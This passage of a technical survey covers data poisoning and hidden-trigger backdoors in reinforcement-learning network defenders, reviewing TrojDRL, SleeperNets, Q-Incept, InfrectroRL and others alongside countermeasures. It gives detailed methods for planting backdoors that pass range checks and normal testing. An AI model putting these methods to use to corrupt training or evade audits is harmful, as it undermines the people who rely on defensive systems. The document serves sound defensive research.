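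In the worked example, the features determine whether the problem is attackable. Suppose the costs are rescaled so that isolation earns 0.9 and waiting earns 0.6. If each action has its own feature, the attacker can lower the weight for isolation without changing the weight for waiting. The agent then learns to wait, so the problem is attackable. If instead a single feature, the expected share of service preserved, describes both actions, its value is 0.9 for isolation and 0.6 for waiting, and its weight is 1. The attacker has to leave the reward for waiting at 0.6, which fixes the weight at 1 and the reward for isolation at 0.9. Making waiting look better would require falsifying its reward every time the agent waits.

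This does not contradict the result of Ma and colleagues, who allowed changes of any size and whose upper bound on the total change grows with the number of records. An attacker has the most freedom when the agent uses a table of separate estimates, because no two actions share a feature. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that even in this case, earlier work had found target policies that an attacker cannot impose when the size of each change is limited.

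They tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, none of them in network defence. A learning method produced linear descriptions of each task, and the researchers collected 100 environments for each prediction, vulnerable or robust. They then attacked the learning agents for up to 20,000 episodes. Judged by the behaviour the agents learned, the results were:

| Task | Attack succeeded where predicted | Attack failed where predicted |
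|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test is useful for screening but cannot certify that an agent is safe, since the attack also succeeded in 12% of the supposedly robust MountainCar environments. The same task could come out as vulnerable or robust depending on the features the learning method found, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues offer no guarantee for the original, non-linear task. A defensive agent's designers might still reduce its exposure by choosing its features carefully. Secrecy would help less, because the researchers also built a black-box attack that estimates the missing information first. Under several assumptions about the learner and the available data, the total effort this attack requires grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is now the number of episodes, so it too needs less effort per episode as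 training continues.

### Early experiments on software-defined networks

In a software-defined network, a central controller decides how switches forward traffic, so a defensive agent can observe and reconfigure the whole network through the controller. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) emulated such a network with 32 nodes and 48 links. The attacker began with three nodes and tried to reach a critical server.

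Each agent received 80 bits, one for each node and link. It had 68 possible actions, such as isolating and patching a node, reconnecting one, or moving the critical server. A detector found 90% of compromised nodes and raised no false alarms. The researchers trained one agent with double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and another with A3C. Without poisoning, the double DQN agent preserved 21 nodes and the A3C agent preserved 20, and both kept the server safe.

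The first attack targeted double DQN and reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards. In each training batch, the attacker looked for the rewards whose reversal would most increase the agent's prediction error. The error rose, but the agent still learned the best actions after a sometimes long delay, probably because large prediction errors do not necessarily favour any particular wrong action. In the worked example, by contrast, altering about 2% of the records was enough because every change affected the same choice.

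The second attack falsified the observation that followed each action by making one clean node look compromised and one compromised node look clean. The attacker chose the pair that most weakened the agent's preference for its current best action. When the attacker had full access to the agent and could choose any nodes, the attack cut the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3 for double DQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

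The comparison between false rewards and false observations is not fair, because the reward attack altered at most 5% of the records while the observation attack could alter all of them. The observation attack changed only 2 of the 80 bits in each record it altered, so its budget looks tiny per step but very large over a whole training run.

Han and colleagues then made the attack more realistic by allowing false alarms on only two nodes and hidden compromises on another two. The agents still preserved fewer than half of the nodes they had preserved without poisoning. Black-box attackers using substitute agents did only slightly less damage. Restricting the attack to the first three steps of each episode made it weaker but still effective. An attacker who knew the best sequence of actions did more harm, especially to double DQN. Steering the agent away from the correct action worked better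 than steering it towards a particular wrong one.

As a countermeasure, the researchers increased positive rewards by 5%, up to a maximum of 1, whenever the agent had chosen its action deliberately instead of at random. This was meant to reinforce good actions that the false observations were discouraging. It made double DQN much less vulnerable to the white-box attack with restricted nodes, but the researchers described the result as preliminary and left attackers who know about the defence to future work. The method would have no effect in CAGE 2, where rewards are never positive.

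### When the attacker sees only part of the network

The larger 2019 experiment, in which a black-box attacker saw 34 or 51 of 100 nodes, also tested a new defence. Without poisoning, the best policies preserved 92 nodes in the first setup and 82 in the second. Han and colleagues reported that their earlier countermeasure did not work well on this network, although the setting had changed only modestly.

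They replaced it with a method they call inversion. The attacker looks for false readings that make the agent's best action look worse, so the defender searches for changes that make it look better. For each record, the training program tries switching the status of every node and keeps the changes that most increase the value of the preferred action, up to an assumed number of false readings. It then trains on the corrected record, either alone or together with the original.

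The researchers tested inversion in the second setup against their strongest attack, which added two false alarms and two hidden compromises per step. The defender assumed one, two or three of each. With inversion, the attacker took the critical server in less than 30% of runs on average, down from almost 100%. Without an attack, the agent usually still learned the best policy, and when double DQN did not, it preserved only one node fewer. However, searching every node slowed training significantly, and losing the critical server in more than a quarter of runs would be unacceptable on most networks.

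Inversion also cannot distinguish a false reading from a true one that makes the preferred action look bad, so it may erase real evidence that the action is wrong. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to exploit this, but the tests used an attack that did not take the defence into account.

Han and colleagues found that random errors did far less harm than errors an attacker chose. The detector could miss up to a quarter of compromised nodes without an obvious effect on the final results, and random false readings were not an effective attack. An agent that tolerates random sensor errors during training may therefore still be easy to poison with chosen ones.

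### Poisoning through ordinary-looking activity

An intruder may be able to influence training without editing any data. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from the US research organisation MITRE and the National Security Agency, built the training framework FARLAND to study this. Besides red and blue agents, it has gray agents that imitate ordinary users by transferring files, sending messages and running programs on other machines.

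In their experiment, a red agent tried to steal a sensitive file from a network with ten hosts. The blue agent received counts of events such as file transfers, web requests and failed connections. It could isolate a host or move it to a decoy network, and its reward was higher for trapping the intruder than for isolating it. The researchers trained it with PPO, A3C and APEX-DQN, a version of DQN that gathers experience on many machines at once. With a suitable learning rate, the APEX-DQN agent learned to let the intruder steal a fake file from the decoy network, and its average reward approached 1.

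They then trained the APEX-DQN agent again with the same settings, but the red agent mixed its attack with activity that resembled ordinary users'. The blue agent failed to learn a suitable policy, and the red agent stole the real file most of the time. The researchers reported this result as learning curves and did not say how much extra activity the red agent produced, so the amount of interference cannot be compared with the 5% of rewards or the two false readings per step in the earlier experiments.

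The experiment also does not show how much the deception corrupted the blue agent's learning. The deception was present throughout training, so the agent may just have faced a harder opponent. Testing the trained agent against the original red agent would help separate the two explanations. If it also failed against that agent, the deception had damaged what it learned.

Molina-Markham and colleagues argue that this kind of attack is more realistic than those of Han and colleagues, because operators can protect logs and traffic with cryptography. That argument is good for data in transit but weaker for reports from a machine where the intruder has root access. FARLAND itself lets intruders replace programs on compromised hosts so that ordinary users' actions fail.

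The researchers also outlined a more deliberate version of the attack, in which the intruder would first calculate which observation would mislead the agent most, then infer which actions on the network would probably produce it. They left the full implications to future work.

In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) used the same experiment to argue for training and testing agents on a wide range of networks, users and attackers instead of one fixed contest. Varied training would better prepare agents for deception that looks ordinary, but it does not help if an attacker can corrupt the data from all of the training environments.

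### What later work changes

Later work, much of it in other domains, supports these experiments' main finding that an attacker does not need full control of training. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, King, Do and Chen (2023) imposed chosen policies by altering only the recorded states of simulated control systems. Calculating changes to states is harder than calculating changes to rewards because it involves products of unknown quantities, but they found an efficient way to do it. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) describes an attacker who does not know how the environment works and alters both the reward and the next state while the agent learns.

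Attackers can also time their attacks according to the agent's performance. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless communication, the attacker reverses or shrinks rewards only when the agent is performing well, so the agent learns that its most useful actions are harmful. This is more selective than the 2018 sign reversals, in which the attacker chose rewards by their effect on the prediction error.

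Some agents learn a model of their environment, which attackers can also target. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) covers attacks that distort this model through its training data, without access to the learning algorithm. The KTH agent described earlier relies on a model of how traffic responds to an intruder. If an operator fitted that model to a live network where an intruder was already active, the agent could learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

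Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that how hard it is to poison a learning agent depends on the structure of the problem as well as on the algorithm. This is the main correction to the early experiments, which could suggest that poisoning is always easy.

### Retraining on live data

Most of the attacks above need some access to the training process. Retraining an agent on data from the network it defends gives that access to any intruder in the network. Han and colleagues assumed this in 2018, describing a defence system that keeps gathering data and updating its model while in use.

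Live datasets are also small, so an attacker needs fewer false records. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a month and isolates a host in 60 of them. By the worked example's arithmetic, 21 false penalties are enough to make it prefer waiting. The intruder may not have to forge any of them. If the intruder sabotages an important service so that it fails shortly after each of 21 isolations, the logs are accurate, but the agent wrongly learns that isolating the hosts caused the failures.

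An intruder could also slow an agent's learning by delaying the data it receives, without falsifying any of it. Huang and colleagues note that an agent learning from stored data tolerates some delay, but one learning in real time can be sensitive to it.

The simplest protection is to freeze the policy, so that nothing the agent experiences during deployment can change its weights. This prevents poisoning during deployment but does not repair a policy poisoned earlier. The agent also cannot adapt as the network and its attackers change. Operators can compromise by freezing the policy between releases and retraining it separately on data they have checked.

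Reviewers can start by checking the data's source, excluding periods when an intruder was active and requiring a second sensor to confirm important readings. They can also use statistical filters. De-Pois, a detection method discussed in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, trains an imitation of the model on clean samples and uses it to identify poisoned ones. Such a filter needs clean samples, and it would not catch the sabotaged service, where every record is genuine.

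A random check of the whole dataset can miss a targeted attack. In the worked example, about 2% of all records are false, so a reviewer who compares 20 random records with independent logs has a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the reviewer checks 20 isolation records instead, the chance of missing the attack falls to about 0.03%, because a third of all isolation records are false. Reviewers should therefore sample each action separately, especially rare ones.

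Limiting rewards can help, but a single limit for all actions may be harmful. DQN commonly restricts rewards to between −1 and 1. In the worked example, this would leave isolation with a penalty of 1 and reduce the average penalty for waiting to 0.4, so the agent would choose to wait even without an attack. A separate limit for isolation works better. If the program rejects any isolation penalty above 2, the average isolation penalty cannot reach 4, however many records the attacker changes.

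In a simulator, the training program can also recompute each reward from the recorded state. In CAGE 2, a range check would catch a reward changed from −10 to +10, but not one changed from −10 to −1, because −1 is a valid reward. Recomputing the reward would expose both changes, unless the attacker had also altered the state or the program. Operators of a live network cannot see its true state, so they have to rely on limits and independent evidence.

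Operators can also keep a trusted replay set of past records that they have verified and stored where neither the agent nor an intruder can change them. Before releasing a retrained policy, they run the old and new versions on the same observations and examine every case where the preferred action differs. In the worked example, the new policy would wait where the old one isolated the host, and the trusted records would still show a penalty of 1 for isolation. The difference might reflect a real change in the network, so someone has to investigate it before deciding which policy to use.

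The comparison only covers situations in the trusted set, so it could miss poisoning that affects how the agent responds to a new type of machine or an unfamiliar attack. It could also miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the stored observations.

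## Planting hidden triggers during training

For a backdoor to work, the agent must score normally without the trigger and take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. The normal scores make a backdoor harder to notice in testing than ordinary poisoning.

Backdoors can also require fewer false records. In the earlier example of isolating a host, the attacker had to falsify more than a third of the isolation records because the genuine ones moved the average back towards the true value. If a trigger never appears in ordinary training, every record that contains it comes from the attacker, so there are no genuine records to offset the false ones.

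### The triggered observation and three measures

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, an early paper on backdoors in agents that play Atari games, describe a triggered observation $\tilde o$ with a mask and a pattern:

$$\tilde o = (1-m)\odot o + m\odot \Delta$$

Here $o$ is the true observation, $m$ is the mask, $\Delta$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The agent receives the pattern's value where the mask is 1 and the true value where it is 0. In the Atari games, the mask selected a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the upper left corner of the screen, and the pattern filled it with a visible shade. For the 52-bit CAGE observation, the mask could select the 13 bits that record scans, and the pattern could be 1 for three particular user machines and 0 for the other ten.

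Let $\pi$ be a normally trained policy and $\tilde\pi$ a backdoored one. $J$ is the expected return without the trigger, $\tilde J$ is the expected return with it, and $a^\dagger$ is the attacker's target action. Three measures describe the backdoor:

- Clean performance is $J(\tilde\pi)$, which should be close to $J(\pi)$.
- Loss of return under the trigger is $J(\pi)-\tilde J(\tilde\pi)$, which the attacker wants to be large.
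- Attack success rate is the average of $\tilde\pi(a^\dagger\mid\tilde o)$ over triggered observations.

As a control, Kiourti and colleagues also test the trigger on the normal agent, whose score should barely change. If the score drops noticeably, the pattern may confuse any agent, so the damage is not evidence of a backdoor.

A high attack success rate does not guarantee a large loss. If the trigger makes a CAGE 2 agent do nothing while the network is healthy, the agent loses no points. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) calculates the success rate by recording a normal episode, adding the trigger to every observation and averaging the probability of the target action. This leaves out the situations an agent would reach after taking the target action for many steps in a row.

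### TrojDRL and BadRL use fixed rewards

The TrojDRL attacker alters what passes between the agent and its environment, but cannot change the learning algorithm or the design of the neural network. At regular intervals, the attacker adds the trigger to an observation and sets the reward for that step to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise.

Kiourti and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of access. A weak attacker, such as the supplier of a rigged training environment, controls only the agent's observations and rewards. A strong attacker, such as a company that trains agents for clients, can also override the agent's actions. It forces the target action on half of the poisoned steps and a different action on the other half, so the agent sees the reward or penalty for both.

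In six Atari games, the targeted attacks needed as few as 20,000 poisoned observations out of 80 million, or 0.025%. With the trigger present, the backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout with the trigger present, they lost a life after an average of 24 observations under the strong attack and 26 under the weak one, compared with 723 for a normal agent. Without the trigger, they lasted 660 and 621 observations, and the normal agent lasted 613. The strong attack's overriding of actions gained the attacker almost nothing in this game.

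*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of poisoned steps by targeting only those where the target action would do the most harm. A wrong move at the start of a Breakout game, for example, may make no difference to the result. The attacker uses a simulator to estimate the value of each action and find the most harmful steps. The attacker also calculates a separate trigger for each observation, chosen so that learning the ordinary task strengthens the backdoor. The researchers report almost 100% success after poisoning 0.003% of training steps, which would be 2,400 steps in a run of 80 million.

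BadRL needs more information than TrojDRL. Cui and colleagues call it a black-box attack because the attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm, but they give the attacker unlimited use of a simulator of the clean environment. Rathbun and colleagues object that optimising the triggers also requires gradients from the victim's policy network. A company could make the attack harder by keeping the simulator of its computer network private, but CybORG is open source, so anyone attacking a CAGE 2 agent already has access to the simulator.

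### Why fixed rewards can fail

Suppose the trigger appears while an intruder controls a server, and the attacker wants the agent to do nothing. Doing nothing leads to a state worth 10 less than the state that follows the best alternative. Take the discounted value of the better state as the baseline, with $\gamma=0.99$ and TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1:

$$\text{target action: } +1-0.99\times 10=-8.9$$

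$$\text{alternative: } -1$$

The target action scores 8.9 below the baseline and the alternative only 1 below, so the agent learns to avoid the target action. The attack fails even though the attacker falsified the reward on every triggered step.

In this example, any constant reward above 4.95 would make the target action better. But the constant an attacker needs varies from state to state, and Rathbun and colleagues proved that no constant works for every problem. An agent that avoids disaster can meet the trigger again and collect the false reward, so raising the reward also raises the value of avoiding disaster.

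Fixed rewards can also worsen clean performance. In another of their examples, the agent takes a slow route to its goal because the longer trip gives it more chances to meet the trigger and collect the reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, this happens once the attacker poisons more than 1% of observations.

### SleeperNets cancels the future

SleeperNets gives each triggered step its own false reward:

$$r'=\mathbb{1}[a=a^\dagger]-\gamma V(s')$$

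The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. When the training program adds the discounted value of that state, the two future terms cancel, so the target action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, regardless of what happens next.

The attacker also corrects the reward on the step before the trigger, so that reaching a triggered observation is worth the same as reaching that observation without the trigger. Otherwise the false rewards would affect the agent's ordinary behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, with both adjustments, an optimal policy always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is optimal for the original task when it is absent. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the true values.

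A real attacker has to estimate those values. The SleeperNets attacker therefore waits until an episode has finished, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each step, and edits the records before the agent learns from them. The attacker needs access to the machine where the agent trains, but changes only observations and rewards.

The researchers tested the attack on PPO agents in six tasks, none of them in network defence. For a fair comparison, they used the version of TrojDRL that cannot override actions and gave BadRL a handmade trigger instead of its optimised ones. Each attack had the same limit on the share of steps it could poison:

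| Task | Limit | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | BadRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Qbert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

The SleeperNets agents kept at least 96.5% of a normal agent's return. In Car Racing, the TrojDRL agent kept only 26.6%, which any tester would notice. All three attacks worked almost perfectly in Breakout, which suggests that it is a poor guide to other domains.

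The main weakness of SleeperNets is the size of its false rewards. Suppose a CAGE 2 agent expects to lose a further 5 points if it restores the server and 15 if it does nothing. SleeperNets would then assign false rewards of 0 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 for restoring and 1 + 0.99 × 15 = 15.85 for doing nothing. Genuine rewards in CAGE 2 are never positive, so a simple range check would catch both.

### Q-Incept keeps rewards within their normal range

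The same three researchers addressed this weakness in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024). They found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards between −5 and +6 in Qbert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the researchers forced every false reward into the genuine range, both attacks became much less successful.

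Their alternative, Q-Incept, also changes the recorded action. The attacker trains its own DQN to estimate how good each of the agent's actions was. After an episode, it mostly picks steps on which the agent did much better or much worse than average and adds the trigger to the observations at those steps. On the good steps, it replaces the recorded action with the target action and sets the reward to the highest seen so far. On the bad steps, it leaves the action unchanged and sets the reward to the lowest seen so far unless that action is the target. It then adjusts the reward on the preceding step, again within the normal range.

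For instance, a CAGE 2 agent might restore a compromised server and then observe a healthier network. The edited record would contain the trigger, the action "do nothing", a reward of 0 and the same healthier network. From many such records, the agent learns that doing nothing fixes the server whenever the trigger is present.

In the worked example, the target action now appears to lead to the better state. It scores 1 above the baseline instead of 8.9 below, while the alternative still scores 1 below. The attacker no longer needs a huge reward to offset the harm the target action causes, because the records don't show that harm.

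Rathbun and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the attack meets both conditions for a backdoor while keeping every reward within the normal range. The practical attack relies on DQN estimates, so the guarantee holds only approximately. In tests on PPO agents, it had a 100% success rate in five of seven tasks, with at most 0.3% of steps poisoned. In Highway Merge, the success rate was 61.6% with 10% of steps poisoned. In a preliminary test against a DQN agent in Qbert, it was 92.6% with 0.5% of steps poisoned.

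Q-Incept passes a range check, but it leaves other evidence. The attacker edits actions only after the episode, so the simulator carries out the original ones. An operator who keeps a separate log of the commands the simulator received could compare it with the agent's training records. Recomputing rewards from a protected copy of the simulator's states would also expose many of the false rewards. On the researchers' machine, training ran about 30% slower under Q-Incept than under SleeperNets.

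### The CAGE 2 experiment

CAGE 2 was one of the seven tasks, so the evidence for backdoors extends to simulated network defence. Rathbun and colleagues trained PPO agents for 5 million steps and made "do nothing" the target action. The trigger was an extra bit appended to the observation, set to 1 on poisoned steps and 0 otherwise. Poisoning began after the first 4% of training, which gave the attacker's DQN time to learn. All three attacks had to keep their rewards within the range seen so far.

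The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results over 100 episodes. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the average score without the trigger:

| Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.1%, −48.6 | 0.0%, −57.8 | 0.0%, −39.3 |
| 1% | 93.2%, −45.5 | 0.1%, −50.2 | 5.6%, −53.1 |
| 1.5% | 100%, −51.0 | 0.5%, −41.4 | 2.2%, −52.8 |
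| 2% | 98.6%, −49.4 | 1.9%, −50.7 | 5.1%, −64.4 |

Q-Incept was the only attack that worked, but it was unreliable at 1%, where its success rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs. When the researchers removed only the action replacement, success at 1% fell below 5%, so choosing the right steps and setting extreme rewards was not enough on this task.

CAGE 2 took much more poisoning than the Atari games, such as Qbert, where Q-Incept reached 98.3% with only 0.03% of steps poisoned. The researchers are unsure why CAGE 2 was harder, but suspect the reason is that it has many actions and doing nothing is almost always a bad choice. Even so, 1% of 5 million steps is only 50,000 records, which a program running on the training machine could easily alter.

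The clean scores vary by 7 to 17 points between runs, so they show no consistent drop from choosing Q-Incept over the other attacks. All are far worse than the top CAGE 2 entry's scores of about −14 and −17 over 100 steps. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can work in a mediocre defender, but a stronger one might be harder or easier to poison. The researchers did not measure how many points the agents lost under the trigger. An agent that does nothing on every step would presumably let the intruder reach the operational server, but a brief trigger might do little damage.

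The main limitation of this result is the choice of trigger. The researchers added a separate bit to the observation so that clean observations could not contain the trigger by accident, which made the attacks easier to compare. An intruder could not switch on that bit by scanning or exploiting a machine. A dishonest supplier could add such a bit and a hidden way to activate it, but a reviewer might ask why it is always 0 in clean data. Removing inputs that never change would eliminate this trigger.

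### Triggers made of normal network values

A trigger in network data could consist entirely of ordinary values, such as scans of three particular machines, which would make it harder to spot than a white patch in the corner of a game image. In the KTH water plant described earlier, the trigger could be a certain combination of packet counts, each within its usual range, or a sequence such as two failed connections to one server followed by a scan of another. A range check would miss these triggers because no single reading would look wrong.

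Experiments in other domains come close to this. In the Safety Car task, Rathbun and colleagues set four distance readings to show an object on each side of the car. A sensor could produce any one of these readings, but not all four at once, because the task contains only one such object. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes an earlier attack on a traffic control system, in which a malicious car activated the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. *BAFFLE* (2022) describes backdoors that an opponent in a two-player game can activate with a series of legal moves, and others whose trigger spans several observations.

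Attackers can also search for an effective trigger instead of designing one by hand. *TooBadRL* (2025) presents a method for choosing when to insert the trigger, which inputs to change and what values to give them. Against PPO agents in four simulated control tasks, it had success rates of 97% to 99.9%, and the agents performed almost normally when the trigger was absent. The same kind of search might work on packet counts, though a network attacker would have to limit it to values that real traffic can produce.

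Triggers made of normal values sometimes occur by chance, which is a problem for the attacker because the training data then contains genuine records of the target action doing harm. In the worked example under Q-Incept, if both actions are equally common, the attacker needs about five poisoned records for every genuine one that contains the trigger. An attacker who poisons 1% of steps therefore needs a trigger that occurs naturally in less than about 0.2% of steps.

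Even that would be risky for the attacker. A test of 1,000 episodes with 100 steps each would contain up to 200 natural triggers, and the agent would make a strange mistake at each one. A careful attacker would choose a much rarer pattern. One that occurs once in a million steps has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that test.

The attacker must also be able to produce the trigger later. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which tested backdoors on a real wheeled robot, points out that attackers can often change only part of what an agent observes. On the CAGE 2 network, the pattern of exactly three scans would fail if someone else had already scanned another machine, because the intruder usually cannot clear that machine's scan bit. A trigger that ignores the other machines would be more reliable but would occur by chance more often.

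### How much access these attacks assume

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, argue that most of this research assumes attackers have unrealistic access. An attacker would have to break into a protected training system, understand private code and write attack scripts that nobody notices. *BAFFLE* also notes that attacks on agents that learn by interacting with an environment often assume the attacker controls that environment or the training process.

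The objection is fair when the attacker is an outside intruder. To repeat the CAGE 2 attack, someone would have to read whole episodes, rewrite observations, actions and rewards before each update, and train a second neural network alongside the first. Anyone with that much control might find it easier to replace the finished agent.

It is less convincing for a training company or an employee who has legitimate access. Poisoning the data also has an advantage over replacing the agent's file at the end. The official training run itself produces the backdoored weights, so the released file passes a check that it matches the run's output.

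Isolating training systems, which Rathbun and colleagues recommend to keep attackers out, does not help when the attacker's code arrives as part of the system. Newer attacks also need less access than those above. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes backdoors that a malicious simulator can plant without changing any rewards. Vyas and colleagues plant backdoors through a shared software component or by editing the weights of a trained agent.

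## Altering the training code: suppliers, shared components and insiders

A team that builds a defensive agent writes only a small part of the code used to train it. For a CAGE 2 defender, the team might download the CybORG simulator, a neural network library such as PyTorch and a collection of learning algorithms such as Stable-Baselines3. The team itself may write little more than some reward settings and a script that starts the training run.

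### From source code to deployment

Vyas and colleagues divide this supply chain into stages based on SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting how developers build and release software. They date an infection from the earliest stage the attacker compromised. For example, if a tampered library plants a backdoor during training, the infection began when the library entered the project.

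The table applies this approach to a CAGE 2 defender:

| Stage | Who can alter it | What a review would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function and training script | The team's developers | An unexplained change to a penalty | A harmful change that looks like tuning |
| Libraries | Their maintainers, or someone who takes over an account or package name | An unfamiliar package or version | Altered code inside a trusted package |
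| Simulator | Its maintainers and the team's developers | A changed rule or red agent script | A rare condition buried in a large codebase |
| Training run | Operators of the training machine or cloud service | Code or settings that differ from the approved ones | Changes made only in memory |
| Packaged weights | Release staff, or a site that hosts the file | A file that differs from the run's output | An edit made before anyone recorded the output |
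| Deployment | Administrators, or an intruder with root on the agent's machine | A changed file on disk | Weights changed only in memory |

Reviewers tend to focus on the team's own code. Vyas and colleagues note that developers seldom inspect or modify shared components, partly because small changes can noticeably worsen training. Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covers the same attacks in more detail and cites a user study in which practitioners were very unlikely to notice backdoors in such peripheral code.

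### TrojanentRL corrupts the experience store

PPO and similar methods store each batch of experience in a rollout buffer until the next update. Every observation, action and reward passes through this buffer, so anyone who controls its code can poison training without changing the team's script or the simulator.

TrojanentRL, an attack by Vyas and colleagues, replaces the buffer with a malicious version. On a small share of steps, this version adds a white patch to the stored game image and changes the reward, much as TrojDRL does, and it handles the rest normally. The policy network keeps its usual design, and the finished agent contains none of the malicious code, but the false records have shaped its weights.

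Teams often respond to a suspected backdoor by retraining the agent. If the malicious buffer is still in place, retraining plants the backdoor again, even if the team redesigns the network and starts from new random weights. Vyas and colleagues infer this from the attack's design and report no retraining experiment, but the reasoning is sound because the new network learns from records falsified in the same way. Retraining with a clean buffer should therefore remove the backdoor.

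The researchers tested the attack on six Atari games, training for 80 million steps and poisoning 0.020% to 0.025% of them. That is at most 20,000 steps per game. They averaged the results over 150 episodes and compared the attack with their own run of TrojDRL:

| Game | Clean score kept | Return lost under trigger | TrojanentRL success | TrojDRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
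| Breakout | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% |
| Qbert | 89.5% | 70.9% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Seaquest | 75.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |

Breakout has four actions, so an agent acting at random would choose the target action 25% of the time. The attack's 29.9% success rate is barely higher, although the trigger still reduced the agent's return by 41%. Vyas argues that lost return matters more than the success rate, and that a low success rate can help an attacker because investigators would notice an agent repeating one strange action. That holds for general sabotage, but an intruder who needs the defender to leave one server alone at a particular moment could not rely on a 30% success rate.

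The low figures may be due more to this implementation than to the attack route. In the tests described earlier, TrojDRL succeeded at least 99% of the time in Breakout, where Vyas and colleagues got 26.9%. The thesis and the paper also describe the TrojanentRL experiment differently. The thesis describes PPO agents trained for 20 million steps, a quarter of the number in the paper, yet its results for the four games it covers match the paper's to two decimal places, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

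A buffer in a network defence project could check for a pattern of scan bits instead of a white patch. A separate simulator log, which would help against Q-Incept, would also expose this attack if it recorded the observations and rewards the simulator sent. Defenders would need to compare the log with the training records for the whole run, because a short test with ordinary observations may never trigger the malicious code.

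### InfrectroRL edits the finished weights

Vyas and colleagues' other attack, InfrectroRL, starts from an agent that someone else trained honestly. The attacker downloads it, changes some of its weights and uploads the result under a similar name, or swaps the file while someone is packaging it for release. Changing the weights takes minutes of computing time and no training data, but the attacker needs to know the network's design and weights.

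The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and turns it into a switch. Its output is

$$q_1(o)=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{n\in\Gamma} w_n o_n+b\Bigr)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of inputs that make up the trigger, $o_n$ is the value of input $n$, $w_n$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant offset. The attacker sets the neuron's weights for all other inputs to zero, so nothing outside the trigger affects it. The trigger value $\Delta_n$ is the highest allowed value where $w_n$ is positive and the lowest where it is zero or negative. The attacker then chooses the offset so that the trigger produces a small positive output:

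$$\lambda=\sum_{n\in\Gamma} w_n\Delta_n+b>0$$

Suppose a trigger uses three bits with the values 1, 1 and 0, and the weights are 1, 1 and −1. With an offset of −1.9, the trigger gives an output of 0.1. If any of the bits differs, the sum falls to −0.9 or lower and the output is zero. Because each bit is either 0 or 1, the switch can't be partly activated, as it might be by a patch of nearly the right brightness in a game image.

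In each later layer, the attacker chooses a neuron that depends on the switch and amplifies its signal. Vyas used $\lambda=0.1$ and an amplification factor of 12, so two amplifications turn 0.1 into 14.4. If that amount is added to the target action's score, the action becomes about 1.8 million times as likely relative to the others. The attacker also sets the output weights so that the signal suppresses every other action.

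The largest network in the agent that won CAGE 2 has only one hidden layer. Changing a hidden neuron would affect 62 input weights, one offset and 36 output weights, which is 99 of the 6,372 numbers in the file. The neuron would also stop performing its original function, which could noticeably affect ordinary play in such a small network.

Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. With the trigger absent, the switch outputs zero, so the edited policy behaves like a policy $\pi_p$ from which someone has removed the affected path. The difference in return is at most

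$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_p)|\le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

$B$ measures the size of the removed weights, $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the policy's actions, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\delta$ limits how differently the environment evolves under the two policies. Removing small weights therefore does less damage and is harder to detect. However, with $\gamma=0.99$ the formula multiplies $\delta$ by 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the formula's limit exceeds the largest possible difference once $\delta$ passes about 0.005. The proof covers only policies with continuous actions and one hidden layer, whereas the Atari agents choose from a short list of actions and use image-processing layers that the researchers left to future work.

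They tested the attack on pretrained PPO agents from a public collection. The last column gives the success rates in the thesis, which covers four of the games:

| Game | Clean score kept | Return lost under trigger | Success in the paper | Success in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
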